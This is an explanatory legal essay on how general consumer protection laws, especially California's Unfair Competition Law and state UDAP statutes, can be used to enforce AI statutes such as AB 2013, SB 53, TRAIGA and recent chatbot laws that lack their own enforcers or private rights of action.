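# Enforcing AI rules through general consumer protection law

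## What happens when an AI rule names no enforcer

Many recent laws on artificial intelligence impose a duty on developers but give injured people no right to sue over a breach, and some name no enforcer at all. When a developer ignores such a duty, prosecutors, agencies and private plaintiffs can use general consumer protection law to punish the breach. This is borrowed enforcement, and the AI law that the developer broke is the predicate law. In the United States, general consumer protection law consists of the Federal Trade Commission Act and at least one statute in each state. Most of these statutes ban unfair or deceptive conduct in any line of business, and every state had one by 1981.

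### Duty, enforcer and remedy

A working legal rule needs a duty, someone with the right to enforce it, and a remedy, which is whatever a court or agency can order after a breach. A legislature can write the duty without providing an enforcer or a remedy.

Suppose a state passes a one-sentence law requiring anyone who offers a chatbot to the public to post a summary of the tests they ran for dangerous medical advice. A company called Larkmoor sells a chatbot to 100,000 people in the state for $20 a month and posts no summary. Larkmoor has broken the law, but the legislature did not settle whether a subscriber or the attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) may sue, or what a judge should order if either won.

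A subscriber who sues on that one sentence may lose before any judge looks at what Larkmoor did. Breaking a statute does not by itself give the victim a right to sue, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010). The test is whether the legislature showed an intent to create that right. Federal law also treats the right to sue as a separate question. In *Davis v. Passman* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court called the question of who may enforce a duty "analytically distinct and prior to" the question of relief, so a court does not consider relief for a plaintiff who has no right to enforce the duty. Mulligan (2010) notes that some federal statutes create rights that only an agency can enforce, while others do not address the right to sue at all.

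Section 351 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to take their workers' tips. An employer who does so commits a misdemeanor and can be fined up to $1,000. According to the law firm Seyfarth, a state department enforces the section and the fines go into the state treasury, so even a successful prosecution would not give the worker any of the fine. In *Lu*, the Court of Appeal nevertheless allowed a casino employee to use section 351 as the basis for a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a general statute with its own remedies.

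Not all AI laws set their own penalties. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). The state's AB 2013, on the disclosure of training data, has no penalty clause. In its 2024 analysis, *AB 2013*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the law to be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

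### What an enforcer can ask for

The legislature could have let subscribers enforce its chatbot rule by giving them a private right of action, a legal right for individuals or organisations, and not only the government, to sue over a breach. That alone would not have troubled Larkmoor much, because few people would hire a lawyer over $20. But in a class action, one or a few subscribers sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, which raises the amount at stake to $2 million for each month of subscriptions. Many consumer statutes also let the court make a losing company pay the winner's lawyers, which makes it more practical to sue over small sums.

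The remedy determines what the plaintiffs could win. An injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, would require Larkmoor to post the summary. That is the most direct cure for breaking a disclosure duty, but no one would receive any money. Restitution returns money that the defendant took from the plaintiff, so a subscriber would get back at most what she had paid. Damages compensate for harm. If another subscriber followed bad advice from the chatbot and ran up a $9,000 hospital bill, only damages would cover it.

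Plaintiffs who win under the UCL can generally get an injunction and restitution but not damages, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999), so the patient could not recover the cost of her hospital bill unless she had some other claim. Statutes in other states often allow broader remedies.

A civil penalty is an amount a company pays to the government, not to its victims, for each violation. *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018), a survey of all fifty states for the National Consumer Law Center, found that most states allowed penalties for breaches of their general consumer protection statutes, with maximums between $1,000 and $50,000. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. At $1,000 a violation, Larkmoor would owe $1,000 if the court counted one missing web page as a single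 breach, and $100 million if it counted one breach per subscriber.

Many agency cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company for years and carries penalties for breach. For an AI developer, the order can matter more than any payment, because the agency and the company can use it to specify details the legislature left out, such as which tests to run, how often, and who checks them.

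### Where the general statutes came from

When Congress passed the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1914, Section 5 banned only "unfair methods of competition", so it protected buyers only when a dishonest seller also hurt his rivals. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in a case about Marmola, a slimming remedy of dried thyroid and laxatives. The FTC had found the remedy ineffective and possibly dangerous, but had not proved that the advertisements took business from any competitor. By its own account, the FTC sued again in 1935 with evidence about rival products and won in 1942. By then U.S. Congress (1938) had amended Section 5 to ban "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" as well, and the agency no longer had to prove harm to competitors. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and consumers have no right to sue under it.

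The states followed a generation later with their own laws against unfair or deceptive acts or practices, known as UDAP statutes. *Are State Consumer Protection Acts Really Little-FTC Acts?* (Butler and Wright, 2010) traces them to three pressures in the late 1960s. The first was public demand, in a country where shoppers no longer knew their shopkeepers. The second was dissatisfaction with the FTC, which the American Bar Association and a team working with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader both attacked in 1969. The legal scholar Richard Posner called it "rudderless" the same year. The third was the weakness of the older remedies. A buyer who sued for deceit had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, and usually had to pay her own lawyer even if she won.

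The FTC developed the most influential model law, first published in 1967. In its 1970 version, the attorney general could seek injunctions, restitution and, for knowing violations, civil penalties. Buyers could sue for their actual loss or $200, whichever was greater, bring class actions, and ask for lawyers' fees. Carter's dating of the adoption of UDAP statutes to the 1970s and 1980s looks too late. Butler and Wright count a statute of some kind in every state by 1981, and Leaffer and Lipson wrote in *Consumer Actions Against Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices* in 1980 that most states had one. Some states added a private right to sue later, and Iowa was the last to do so, around 2009.

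California's UCL is older and developed separately. The Legislative Intent Service's *Business and Professions Code Section 17200* (2024) traces it to a section of the Civil Code of 1872 that the legislature rewrote in 1933 to cover unfair or fraudulent business practices. The legislature added the word "unlawful" in 1963 and moved the text to its present place in 1977. Howard (1979) found in *Former Civil Code Section 3369* that courts took almost thirty years to read the statute according to its plain meaning.

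The California Supreme Court gave the word "unlawful" practical force in *Barquis v. Merchants Collection Association* (1972). The plaintiffs alleged that a debt collector routinely sued people in distant counties, in violation of the statutes on where such suits belong, because debtors would not travel to answer them. The debtors had a right to move the case, but the trip or the lawyer cost too much for a small debt. Taking the allegations as true, the court held that a business that repeatedly breaks such statutes engages in an unlawful business practice, which a court can stop with an injunction. It also rejected the collector's argument that the unfair competition statute dealt only with harm to competitors.

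### Why legislatures wrote them in open terms

In 1914 Congress considered listing forbidden practices, but instead left the FTC and the courts to define them case by case. The conference report on the bill called definition "an endless task", and the FTC (1980) explained in its policy statement on unfairness that a list would soon be out of date and would leave loopholes. California's courts read their own statute in the same way. In *Barquis* the court quoted a 1935 decision about the "new schemes" that people would invent, and the same passage repeats the maxim that there can be no right without a remedy. Carter points out that in states that kept to a closed list, anyone with a new method of cheating falls outside it.

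Vague wording can make it hard for businesses to know what is allowed, and the FTC conceded in 1980 that uncertainty about unfairness had been "honestly troublesome" for some of them. Critics of the state statutes argue that vague bans, combined with private suits and generous awards, also invite weak claims. Butler and Wright tested this by asking a panel of consumer protection experts, a "shadow" FTC, to judge a sample of state claims by the federal standard. In nearly half of the cases that plaintiffs had won, the panel found no conduct that it thought illegal under that standard. The finding shows that private suits differ greatly from what the FTC would pursue. It is weaker evidence that the suits lacked merit, because most states tell their courts at most to consult the FTC's interpretations, not to follow them.

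California took a different approach. In *Cel-Tech*, the court reasoned that the legislature could make the ban in the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) sweeping because the law's remedies are mild. A plaintiff who wins gets an injunction and her money back, but not triple damages.

### Four ways to reach an AI developer

Between them, these statutes give an enforcer four ways to bring a claim against a company like Larkmoor.

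- A court borrows the breached law. Larkmoor broke the disclosure statute, so it committed an unlawful business practice, and the UCL supplies the remedy. The part of the UCL that does this is the unlawful prong.
- The legislature deems the breach a UDAP violation. It adds a line to the AI law declaring that anyone who breaks it has also broken the state's UDAP statute, and the remedies of that statute come with it.
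- The company deceived people. Larkmoor advertised that doctors had tested the chatbot, and no doctor had.
- The practice was unfair in itself. Larkmoor told no lies, but it released a product that did serious harm which its users could not reasonably have avoided, without benefits large enough to make up for it.

Borrowing and deeming both depend on a violation of an AI rule, and only they count as borrowed enforcement. Claims of deception and unfairness need no AI rule, so they work even in a state that has never passed one. They would also survive the repeal of Larkmoor's disclosure law, while a claim that borrows that law would fail. However, they require more proof. An attorney general can show an unlawful practice with little more than the statute and Larkmoor's empty web page, but she needs a misleading statement or omission to show deception and evidence of injury to show unfairness.

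The line between the two groups is somewhat blurred, because violating a statute can help prove unfairness. The FTC wrote in 1980 that it looks to statutes and court decisions for evidence that a practice injures consumers. It added that the policy behind them should be widely shared, not the isolated decision of a single state. By that standard, one state's rule about chatbot tests would carry little weight.

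## How California's Unfair Competition Law enforces other statutes

Under the unlawful prong of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a plaintiff can rely on a single state's rule even if no other state shares the policy behind it. Since 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the breach, but this condition does not apply to public prosecutors.

### From a breach to a remedy

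The UCL bans "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice." The "or" makes each adjective a separate ground for suing. A claim that a practice is unlawful has four steps. Larkmoor's missing test summary can illustrate them if the chatbot rule is a California law.

The plaintiff starts by identifying a business act or practice. The statute once covered only a "practice", which courts took to mean more than a single transaction. According to the history in the California Supreme Court's *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc.* (1998), the legislature added the word "act" in 1992 and also allowed injunctions over past conduct. One missing summary could therefore be enough, and posting it after being sued would not by itself prevent a court from issuing an injunction against Larkmoor.

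Courts have allowed Unfair Competition Law claims predicated on violations of the Penal Code, a statute on mobile home parks, a civil rights act, federal regulations on savings institutions, and insurers' judge-made duty of good faith. A rule about chatbot tests would be an ordinary addition to that list.

The plaintiff must then prove the breach under the predicate law's own terms. If the chatbot rule exempted small companies and Larkmoor was small, it would not have breached the rule. In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Supreme Court repeated an earlier holding that a defendant keeps whatever defenses the predicate law gives it. The defendant can also argue that the remedy would be inequitable, and the judge may refuse an injunction or restitution even after the plaintiff has proved an unlawful practice.

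A plaintiff who sues under the UCL can get an injunction and restitution instead of the predicate law's own remedies. Selling cigarettes to a child is a misdemeanor, for example, but a UCL judgment over the sale is not a conviction. A UCL claim is a poor substitute for a direct claim under a law that allows triple damages, but a large improvement when the predicate law has no remedy. The UCL does not itself award lawyers' fees, although a successful plaintiff can ask for them under a separate California statute on suits that enforce important public rights. Public prosecutors can also seek civil penalties.

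The other two prongs, fraudulent and unfair, do not require a violation of another law. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive, which includes false advertising. Unfairness is harder to define. When one competitor sues another, the court has required a threatened breach of antitrust law, conduct that offends the policy of those laws, or some other significant harm to competition. The test for consumer suits was still unsettled when the court decided *Zhang*. Some lower courts required the claim to rest on a policy stated in a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation. Others weighed the harm to the victim against the business's reasons, and one applied something close to the FTC's test of substantial injury that buyers could not avoid.

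### A law that only public officials can enforce

The UCL claim in *Stop Youth Addiction* was based on section 308 of the Penal Code, which forbids the sale of tobacco to minors and which only public lawyers can enforce. A for-profit corporation called Stop Youth Addiction sued the retailer Lucky Stores, alleging that it sold cigarettes to children who became addicted and kept buying them as adults. The corporation asked for an injunction and $10 billion in restitution, payable to the State of California. The trial court dismissed the case, but the Court of Appeal revived it.

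Lucky argued that a private party with no right to sue under section 308 could not get one through the UCL. The California Supreme Court had already called the existence of a private right in the predicate law "immaterial" in a 1983 case about breakfast cereal. In Lucky's case, the court explained that the legislature gave private plaintiffs the power to sue when it wrote the UCL, so it did not have to grant that power again in each law a plaintiff might borrow.

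Lucky also argued that section 308, together with a later act on tobacco inspections, formed a complete scheme that left no room for private suits. The court relied on section 17205 of the UCL, which adds the UCL's remedies to those of all other state laws "unless otherwise expressly provided". No one identified an express provision in the tobacco laws, though the legislature had written such provisions elsewhere. It had made the remedies in its item-pricing law exclusive, and in a statute on patterns of fraud and embezzlement it had barred a second action under the UCL over the same acts. The court added that there is a strong presumption against the implied repeal of a statute. It did not decide whether the legislature could ever withdraw UCL remedies by implication, a question that matters in the insurance cases below.

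The justices only had to decide whether the complaint stated a claim, and some doubted the case would get much further. Justice Baxter, who agreed with the result, thought the $10 billion looked like compensation for the state's health care costs and so would count as damages, which the UCL does not allow. He also worried that Lucky might have to pay twice, since rival shops and the young smokers were not parties and could still sue.

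### Conduct that another law permits

In the 1990s the federal government licensed only two companies to provide cellular service in Los Angeles. One of them, L.A. Cellular, sold telephones below cost to attract subscribers, each of whom it valued at about $1,500. Independent dealers could sell telephones but not service, so they could not make up such losses. Several of them sued, and in *Cel-Tech* (1999) the California Supreme Court set the outer limit of the UCL.

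California's Unfair Practices Act forbids sales below cost only when the seller's purpose is to injure competitors or destroy competition. Violations carry triple damages and up to six months in jail. The trial judge found that L.A. Cellular had harmed the dealers but had meant only to compete with the other carrier, so it had not broken the act. L.A. Cellular then argued that any sale the act did not forbid was lawful and therefore could not be unfair competition.

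The court reasoned that a statute does not make conduct lawful just by not forbidding it. It gave the example of the robbery statute, which does not make murder unlawful but does not make it lawful either. The legislature had reserved severe punishment for sellers who set out to do harm, but that did not mean it approved every other sale below cost. The dealers' claim of unfairness could go to a new trial.

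The UCL cannot be used against conduct protected by what the court in *Cel-Tech* called a "safe harbor", which exists if another provision bars the lawsuit or clearly permits the conduct. The court said "the safety must be more than the absence of danger", so it is not enough that no other law prohibits the conduct. California's litigation privilege does qualify. It gives absolute immunity from most civil suits over communications made in the course of litigation, and in *Rubin v. Green* (1993) it defeated a mobile home park owner's UCL claim against a law firm over the way it had recruited his residents as clients. An exemption can have the same effect. California's packaging law generally exempts wholesalers and retailers, and in 1980 a Court of Appeal refused to let the attorney general hold them liable through the UCL instead. The court in *Cel-Tech* took no position on that result, but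 it agreed that the UCL cannot be used to get around an express exclusion.

In unfairness cases such as *Cel-Tech*, the question is usually whether some law permits the conduct. A plaintiff suing under the unlawful prong already alleges that the defendant broke a specific law, so the defendant more often looks for a provision that bars the lawsuit. The hardest cases are those where a court or legislature has previously refused to let private plaintiffs sue.

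### A right to sue that courts or Congress withdrew

California's Unfair Insurance Practices Act lists improper ways of doing insurance business, such as failing to settle a claim promptly and fairly when liability is reasonably clear. In 1979, the state's highest court voted four to three to let a woman who had fallen in a supermarket sue the supermarket's insurer under the act. The court overruled that decision in *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Companies* (1988). According to *Zhang*, it did so because other states' courts had not followed the 1979 ruling, parts of the legislative history suggested that only the Insurance Commissioner could enforce the act, and the ruling had multiplied lawsuits and raised insurance costs. *Moradi-Shalal* did not affect older claims such as fraud and, for policyholders, breach of contract.

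Plaintiffs promptly refiled the same complaints as unfair competition claims, and the Courts of Appeal rejected them. In 1995, however, the Supreme Court let an insurance agency sue under the UCL over an alleged conspiracy that violated both the insurance act and the state's antitrust statute, because the antitrust violation could support the claim on its own.

Yanting Zhang's case tested how far that exception went. After a fire at her commercial property, she accused her insurer, California Capital, of delaying and underpaying her claim, and of advertising prompt payment with no intention of paying what claims were worth. The insurance act forbids both kinds of conduct, so California Capital argued that she was pleading around *Moradi-Shalal*. The California Supreme Court let her continue because false advertising and bad faith toward a policyholder also violate other law.

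People often describe the Zhang decision as broader than it is. *The Bang from Zhang*, a newsletter from the law firm Carlton Fields, gave as the key holding that practices violating the insurance act can support a UCL claim. This is true but misleading, because the court also held that a plaintiff may not base a UCL claim on the act's list of unfair practices. Zhang would have lost if she had been able to show only a breach of the insurance act. The holding also covers only policyholders who sue their own insurer, and the court expressly left aside people who have a claim against someone else's insurer.

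Justice Werdegar, joined by Justice Liu, agreed that Zhang could sue but thought the court was wrong to rule out the insurance act as a predicate law. In her view, *Moradi-Shalal* had held only that the legislature did not create a right to sue, not that it had forbidden one, and the court's decisions since 1998 had relied on that distinction. Her argument has some force, because the majority identified no express words in the insurance act that exclude the UCL, and a 1988 ballot measure had expressly made insurers subject to the unfair business practices laws. The majority answered that the legislature had considered private suits under the act and decided against them. So a defendant may be able to find a bar in a statute's history and in earlier case law, even though the court in *Stop Youth Addiction* had stressed the word "expressly".

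The California Supreme Court decided *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) on the same day. The UCL claim in that case was based on the federal Truth in Savings Act, which regulates what banks must tell their depositors. Congress originally let customers sue for their actual losses plus, in an individual case, $100 to $1,000. It capped class actions at $500,000 or one percent of the bank's net worth, whichever was less. It then repealed the right to sue, effective September 2001. Bank of America customers later brought a class action under the UCL over missing disclosures, which according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Rose, et al. v. Bank of America* (2013) concerned a $3 fee for enclosing cancelled checks with statements.

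The lower courts dismissed the case because Congress had repealed the right to sue, which looks more like a decision against private suits than silence does. The California Supreme Court reversed. When Congress removed the right to sue, it kept a section that preserves state laws on the disclosure of account terms if they are consistent with the federal act. The bank conceded that California could have copied the federal rules into a state statute with its own right to sue, and the court saw no reason to treat borrowing them through a general law differently. The bank also pointed out that Congress had declined to restore the right to sue in 2001, but that showed nothing about what Congress thought of state remedies. Bank of America asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* advised against it.

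Lawyers interpreted the two decisions in opposite ways. The UCL Practitioner's *Supreme Court Reconfirms Broad Scope of UCL's "Unlawful" Prong* (2013) said they reaffirmed that a plaintiff can borrow any law, whether or not it has a private right of action. Seyfarth, which took the defendants' side, said that the court had adopted a general rule against such claims where lawmakers meant to bar private enforcement, and that both plaintiffs had won on exceptions.

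Each reading is right about a different kind of statute. If the predicate law only leaves private people without a right to sue, or assigns enforcement to public officials, a UCL claim can go ahead. If another provision bars private suits or clearly permits the conduct, the claim fails unless the plaintiff can point to some other violation, as Zhang could, or to a clause that preserves state law, as the bank's customers could. In practice, the difficulty is determining whether the legislature ruled out the claim or just didn't address it.

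### The objection that courts create remedies the legislature withheld

A legislature may deliberately omit a private right of action because it wants an agency to choose the cases, or because it thinks a duty is worth imposing only if it does not lead to a flood of lawsuits. On this view, a court that lets private plaintiffs enforce the statute through the UCL undoes the legislature's choice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Rose* that plaintiffs would be able to "plead around" the missing right. In *Stop Youth Addiction*, the state's attorney general argued against the plaintiff on the ground that private suits over crimes would encourage vigilante justice.

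Justice Brown's dissent in *Stop Youth Addiction* contains the best evidence for the objection. The plaintiff corporation had no employees, and its only shareholder was its lawyer's mother. The lawyer had filed eight nearly identical cases against almost 2,000 defendants, most of them apparently small retailers, seeking more than $50 billion in total. His letters told the defendants that whoever stayed in the case longest would pay the most in fees. The majority did not defend this conduct, but replied that judges can punish lawsuits brought for an improper purpose and that complaints about who may sue belonged with the legislature. In 2004, California's voters limited private suits to people who had suffered a loss themselves.

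In *Rose* the court answered the objection by holding that a UCL action does not "enforce" the law on which it relies. The UCL uses the other law only to define what is unlawful, then applies its own remedies, which are narrower than damages. It also has a different purpose, which is to stop a business from gaining an unfair advantage over customers and over competitors who obey the law. Because the legislature chose to ban "any unlawful" practice, a court that applies those words is not inventing a remedy.

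The argument that a UCL suit enforces nothing but the UCL is not very convincing on its own. An order to make the disclosures that the federal act requires affects a bank in much the same way whether a judge issues it under the UCL or the federal act. The Chamber's case summary reports that the court recognized a private right "to enforce" the banking law, a description the court had rejected. The court also dismissed a formal distinction that the bank proposed. When the bank argued that California could copy the federal rules but not borrow them, the court said that it was putting form above substance.

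The difference in remedies is a better answer. The bank's customers could no longer obtain compensation, fixed sums for each plaintiff or an automatic right to lawyers' fees, because Congress had taken these away. They could ask for an order to comply and for their money back. The court declined to say whether it would have reached the same result if the UCL allowed damages, which weakens *Rose* as a model for states whose general consumer statutes do allow them.

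The legislature can also prevent private plaintiffs from borrowing a statute by adding one sentence that makes the statute's remedies exclusive, as the item-pricing law shows. Legislators have known since at least 1983 that private plaintiffs can borrow statutes, so those who still leave that sentence out have little reason to complain when it happens. This argument is weaker for Congress, which does not write its laws with one state's unfair competition statute in mind.

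### California's training-data law

AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, fits this pattern closely. It requires developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text or images, to post information about their training data on their websites. The duty covers systems made available to Californians since January 2022, and Goodwin (2026) counts twelve categories of required information. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed the June 2024 version of the bill, in which the categories included the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contained personal information or copyrighted material, whether the developer had bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data. That version exempted systems whose sole purpose was security or aircraft operation, and systems made for national defense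 and available only to the federal government.

When the bill reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in April 2024, it covered all kinds of AI and required a description of each dataset. The committee feared that competitors could use these descriptions to reconstruct a developer's exact training data, and proposed a "high-level summary" instead. The bill was later limited to generative AI.

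An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce also asked for a clause ruling out private lawsuits. The committee, which expected enforcement through the UCL, saw no need for the clause because bills normally set out what people may or must do and do not list "actions that are not meant to be taken." A developer could quote those words to argue that lawmakers never meant private people to sue. But the same paragraph of the committee's analysis names the UCL, which private people can use. Under *Cel-Tech*, a developer also needs an actual bar to the suit, and an unexplained assumption in a committee analysis falls far short of that. The analysis is equally weak proof that the legislature wanted private suits, since it reflects one committee's view of an early draft, but a UCL plaintiff does not have to prove that the legislature wanted them.

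Offering a chatbot to the public is a business practice, and AB 2013 can serve as a predicate law like any other state statute. A developer who posts no summary of its training data has plainly broken AB 2013. A developer who posts three vague paragraphs is a harder case, because the law does not define the "high-level" summary it requires, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. A court would have to decide how much detail is enough before it could find a violation to support an Unfair Competition Law claim.

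The law provides no remedies of its own and has no exclusive-remedy clause that could block the claim. No agency has sole charge of the law, so a developer could not argue, as insurers did, that the legislature had entrusted the whole subject to one official. The exemptions are the nearest thing to a safe harbor. A company with an exempt security system breaks no duty by staying silent, and it could cite the packaging case to argue that a plaintiff should not be able to challenge that silence as unfair.

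Law firms expect the UCL to apply. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026* told clients that the UCL allows both public and private enforcement, provided that a private plaintiff meets its harm requirements. This could exclude many users, because AB 2013 also covers free services, and someone who paid nothing for a chatbot will struggle to show a loss of money.

No court appears to have ruled yet on a UCL claim based on AB 2013. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted in January that the law had not been enforced. The main litigation so far is a suit against the attorney general by xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, which wants the law struck down. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI's appeal was pending in July 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the judge accepted that xAI had a real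 enough fear of enforcement to bring the case, partly because the attorney general had not ruled out enforcing the law. That finding allowed xAI to sue even though AB 2013 names no enforcer, but it does not settle whether a UCL claim would succeed.

CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) records that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures. If other large developers do the same, the first UCL case may well depend on whether a published summary is detailed enough.

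## What AI statutes say about who may enforce them

Unlike AB 2013, most AI laws have a clause that names an enforcer. The exact wording of that clause determines whether anyone else can use a general consumer protection statute. For example, authorizing the attorney general to seek a penalty does not by itself bar private people from relying on the law in another kind of lawsuit.

### Penalties that only the attorney general can collect

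California's *SB 53* (2025) regulates frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General."

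The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and put lighter duties on developers with revenues below $500 million.

These smaller developers must still publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty applies only to large developers, so the act has no sanction for a smaller company that ignores these duties. The act also gives the attorney general no power to seek an injunction over a safety framework, so an attorney general who wants a court to order a developer to publish or follow its framework must rely on another law.

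New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, puts similar duties on frontier developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private parties cannot sue under the act.

Texas went further with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect in January 2026 and bans, among other things, AI systems built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general has "exclusive authority" to enforce it, apart from a limited role for licensing agencies, and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix. The act also rules out private suits based on it, whether for a violation of the act "or any other law", a phrase that SB 53 does not include.

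### Breaches that count as unfair or deceptive practices

A legislature can instead treat a breach of its AI law as a violation of the state's UDAP statute, but that also allows private lawsuits if the UDAP statute does. Colorado and Connecticut had to add clauses to give their attorneys general the statute's remedies without also allowing private lawsuits.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before that act took effect. From January 1, 2027, it will cover automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. Companies must tell people that they use such a system, explain its role in any unfavorable decision, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

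The act adds a breach of these duties to the list of deceptive practices in the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. It also makes the duties "enforceable exclusively by the attorney general" and overrides any inconsistent part of the Consumer Protection Act. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

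Suppose a Colorado lender rejects a customer because of an automated score and never tells her about the system. Only the attorney general can act on the missing notice. If the lender also falsely advertised that a person reviews every application, the customer could still try to sue over the advertisement. Her deception claim would not depend on the AI law, which preserves existing rights under the Consumer Protection Act.

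Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Public Act 26-15, 2026) covers AI subscriptions, companion chatbots and automated hiring tools. It makes a violation in any of these areas an unfair or deceptive trade practice that "shall be enforced solely by the Attorney General". In most cases it also says that section 42-110g, the part of the state's UDAP statute that lets private people sue, does not apply, and that nothing in the act's own section provides a basis for a private right of action. The legislature used this model in eight sections of three acts in its 2026 session, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session CUTPA Developments* (2026).

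The section that protects minors from companion chatbots has the word "solely" but not the two sentences that follow it elsewhere. A parent could argue that the legislature left them out on purpose to allow private lawsuits. The operator would answer that "solely" is enough to rule them out. This is probably the better argument, because it is hard to see what else the word could mean.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) regulates much of the same conduct as Connecticut's chatbot sections. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and require operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide and to take measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. Washington's legislature declared a violation to be "an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce" and did not reserve enforcement to the attorney general, so the private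 right to sue in the state's Consumer Protection Act applies.

Plaintiffs in Washington can seek an injunction, lawyers' fees and actual damages, which a court may triple, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* gives a $25,000 cap on the tripling. But the Consumer Protection Act covers injury to business or property, so a family may not be able to recover for the psychological harm the legislature wrote the chatbot law to prevent.

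### A right to sue in the AI law itself

California's SB 243 of 2025, also on companion chatbots, lets anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation sue without relying on a UDAP statute. They can seek an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A user with an SB 243 claim would gain little from the UCL's narrower remedies. The UCL is more useful to public prosecutors, because SB 243 has no penalty for them to seek.

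Oregon's 2026 law on AI companions has the same $1,000 minimum. Morgan Lewis pointed out that the law does not define a "violation". If an operator broke the same rule in twenty conversations with one user, a court would have to decide whether the operator owed her $1,000 or $20,000.

### A clause against borrowing

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, whose regulations now cover some automated decisions, lets people sue over certain data breaches. Section 1798.150(c) of the Civil Code prevents private plaintiffs from using the rest of the act as "the basis for a private right of action under any other law". If a company violates the act by ignoring a customer's request to delete her data, she cannot sue over the violation as an unlawful practice under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The clause mentions only private suits, so its wording does not stop a public prosecutor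 from using the UCL.

Legislatures more often write that a law "creates no private right of action", which probably does not bar a UCL suit in California. The phrase means that the law itself gives no one a right to sue, but under *Stop Youth Addiction* a UCL plaintiff does not need that right. To bar her suit, the legislature has to mention other laws, as Texas did in TRAIGA and Colorado did in its privacy act. The Colorado act, as Counsel Stack's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 6-1-1311* (2026) reproduces it, excludes private suits for violations of the act "or any other law".

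The table compares these laws. The last column concerns borrowing by people other than the attorney general.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty or award | Private suit | Room for borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 (training data) | None named | None | None in the act | Wide, through the UCL |
| California SB 53 (frontier developers) | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | None over safety frameworks | Disputed |
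| New York RAISE Act (frontier developers) | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | No | Little, since New York gives private plaintiffs no equivalent of the unlawful prong |
| Texas TRAIGA (banned uses of AI) | Attorney general, with a limited role for licensing agencies | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | Barred | None for private plaintiffs |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | No | None for the act's own duties |
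| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 (subscriptions, chatbots, hiring) | Attorney general | $5,000 per willful violation under the UDAP statute | No | None, with some doubt about the section on minors |
| Washington HB 2225 (companion chatbots) | Attorney general and injured users | For users, damages that a court may triple, with a $25,000 cap on the increase | Yes, through the UDAP statute | Built into the act |
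| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Yes | Open, but mainly useful to public prosecutors |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Attorney general and the state privacy agency | About $8,000 per intentional violation | Data breaches only | Closed to private plaintiffs |

### Whether anyone else can use SB 53

SB 53 is the hardest of these laws to classify because the legislature gave the attorney general the power to seek the penalty but did not include a ban like the one in the privacy act. Suppose Larkmoor has become a large frontier developer. Its published safety framework promises outside testing before every release, but the company releases a model without any. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million. It is disputed whether a subscriber or a county's district attorney can bring a UCL claim over the same breach.

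Section 17205 of the UCL, on which the court relied in *Stop Youth Addiction*, makes the UCL's remedies "cumulative" (text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 17205*, 2026). The plaintiff can therefore add a UCL claim to whatever SB 53 offers, unless the developer can point to statutory language that expressly bars it.

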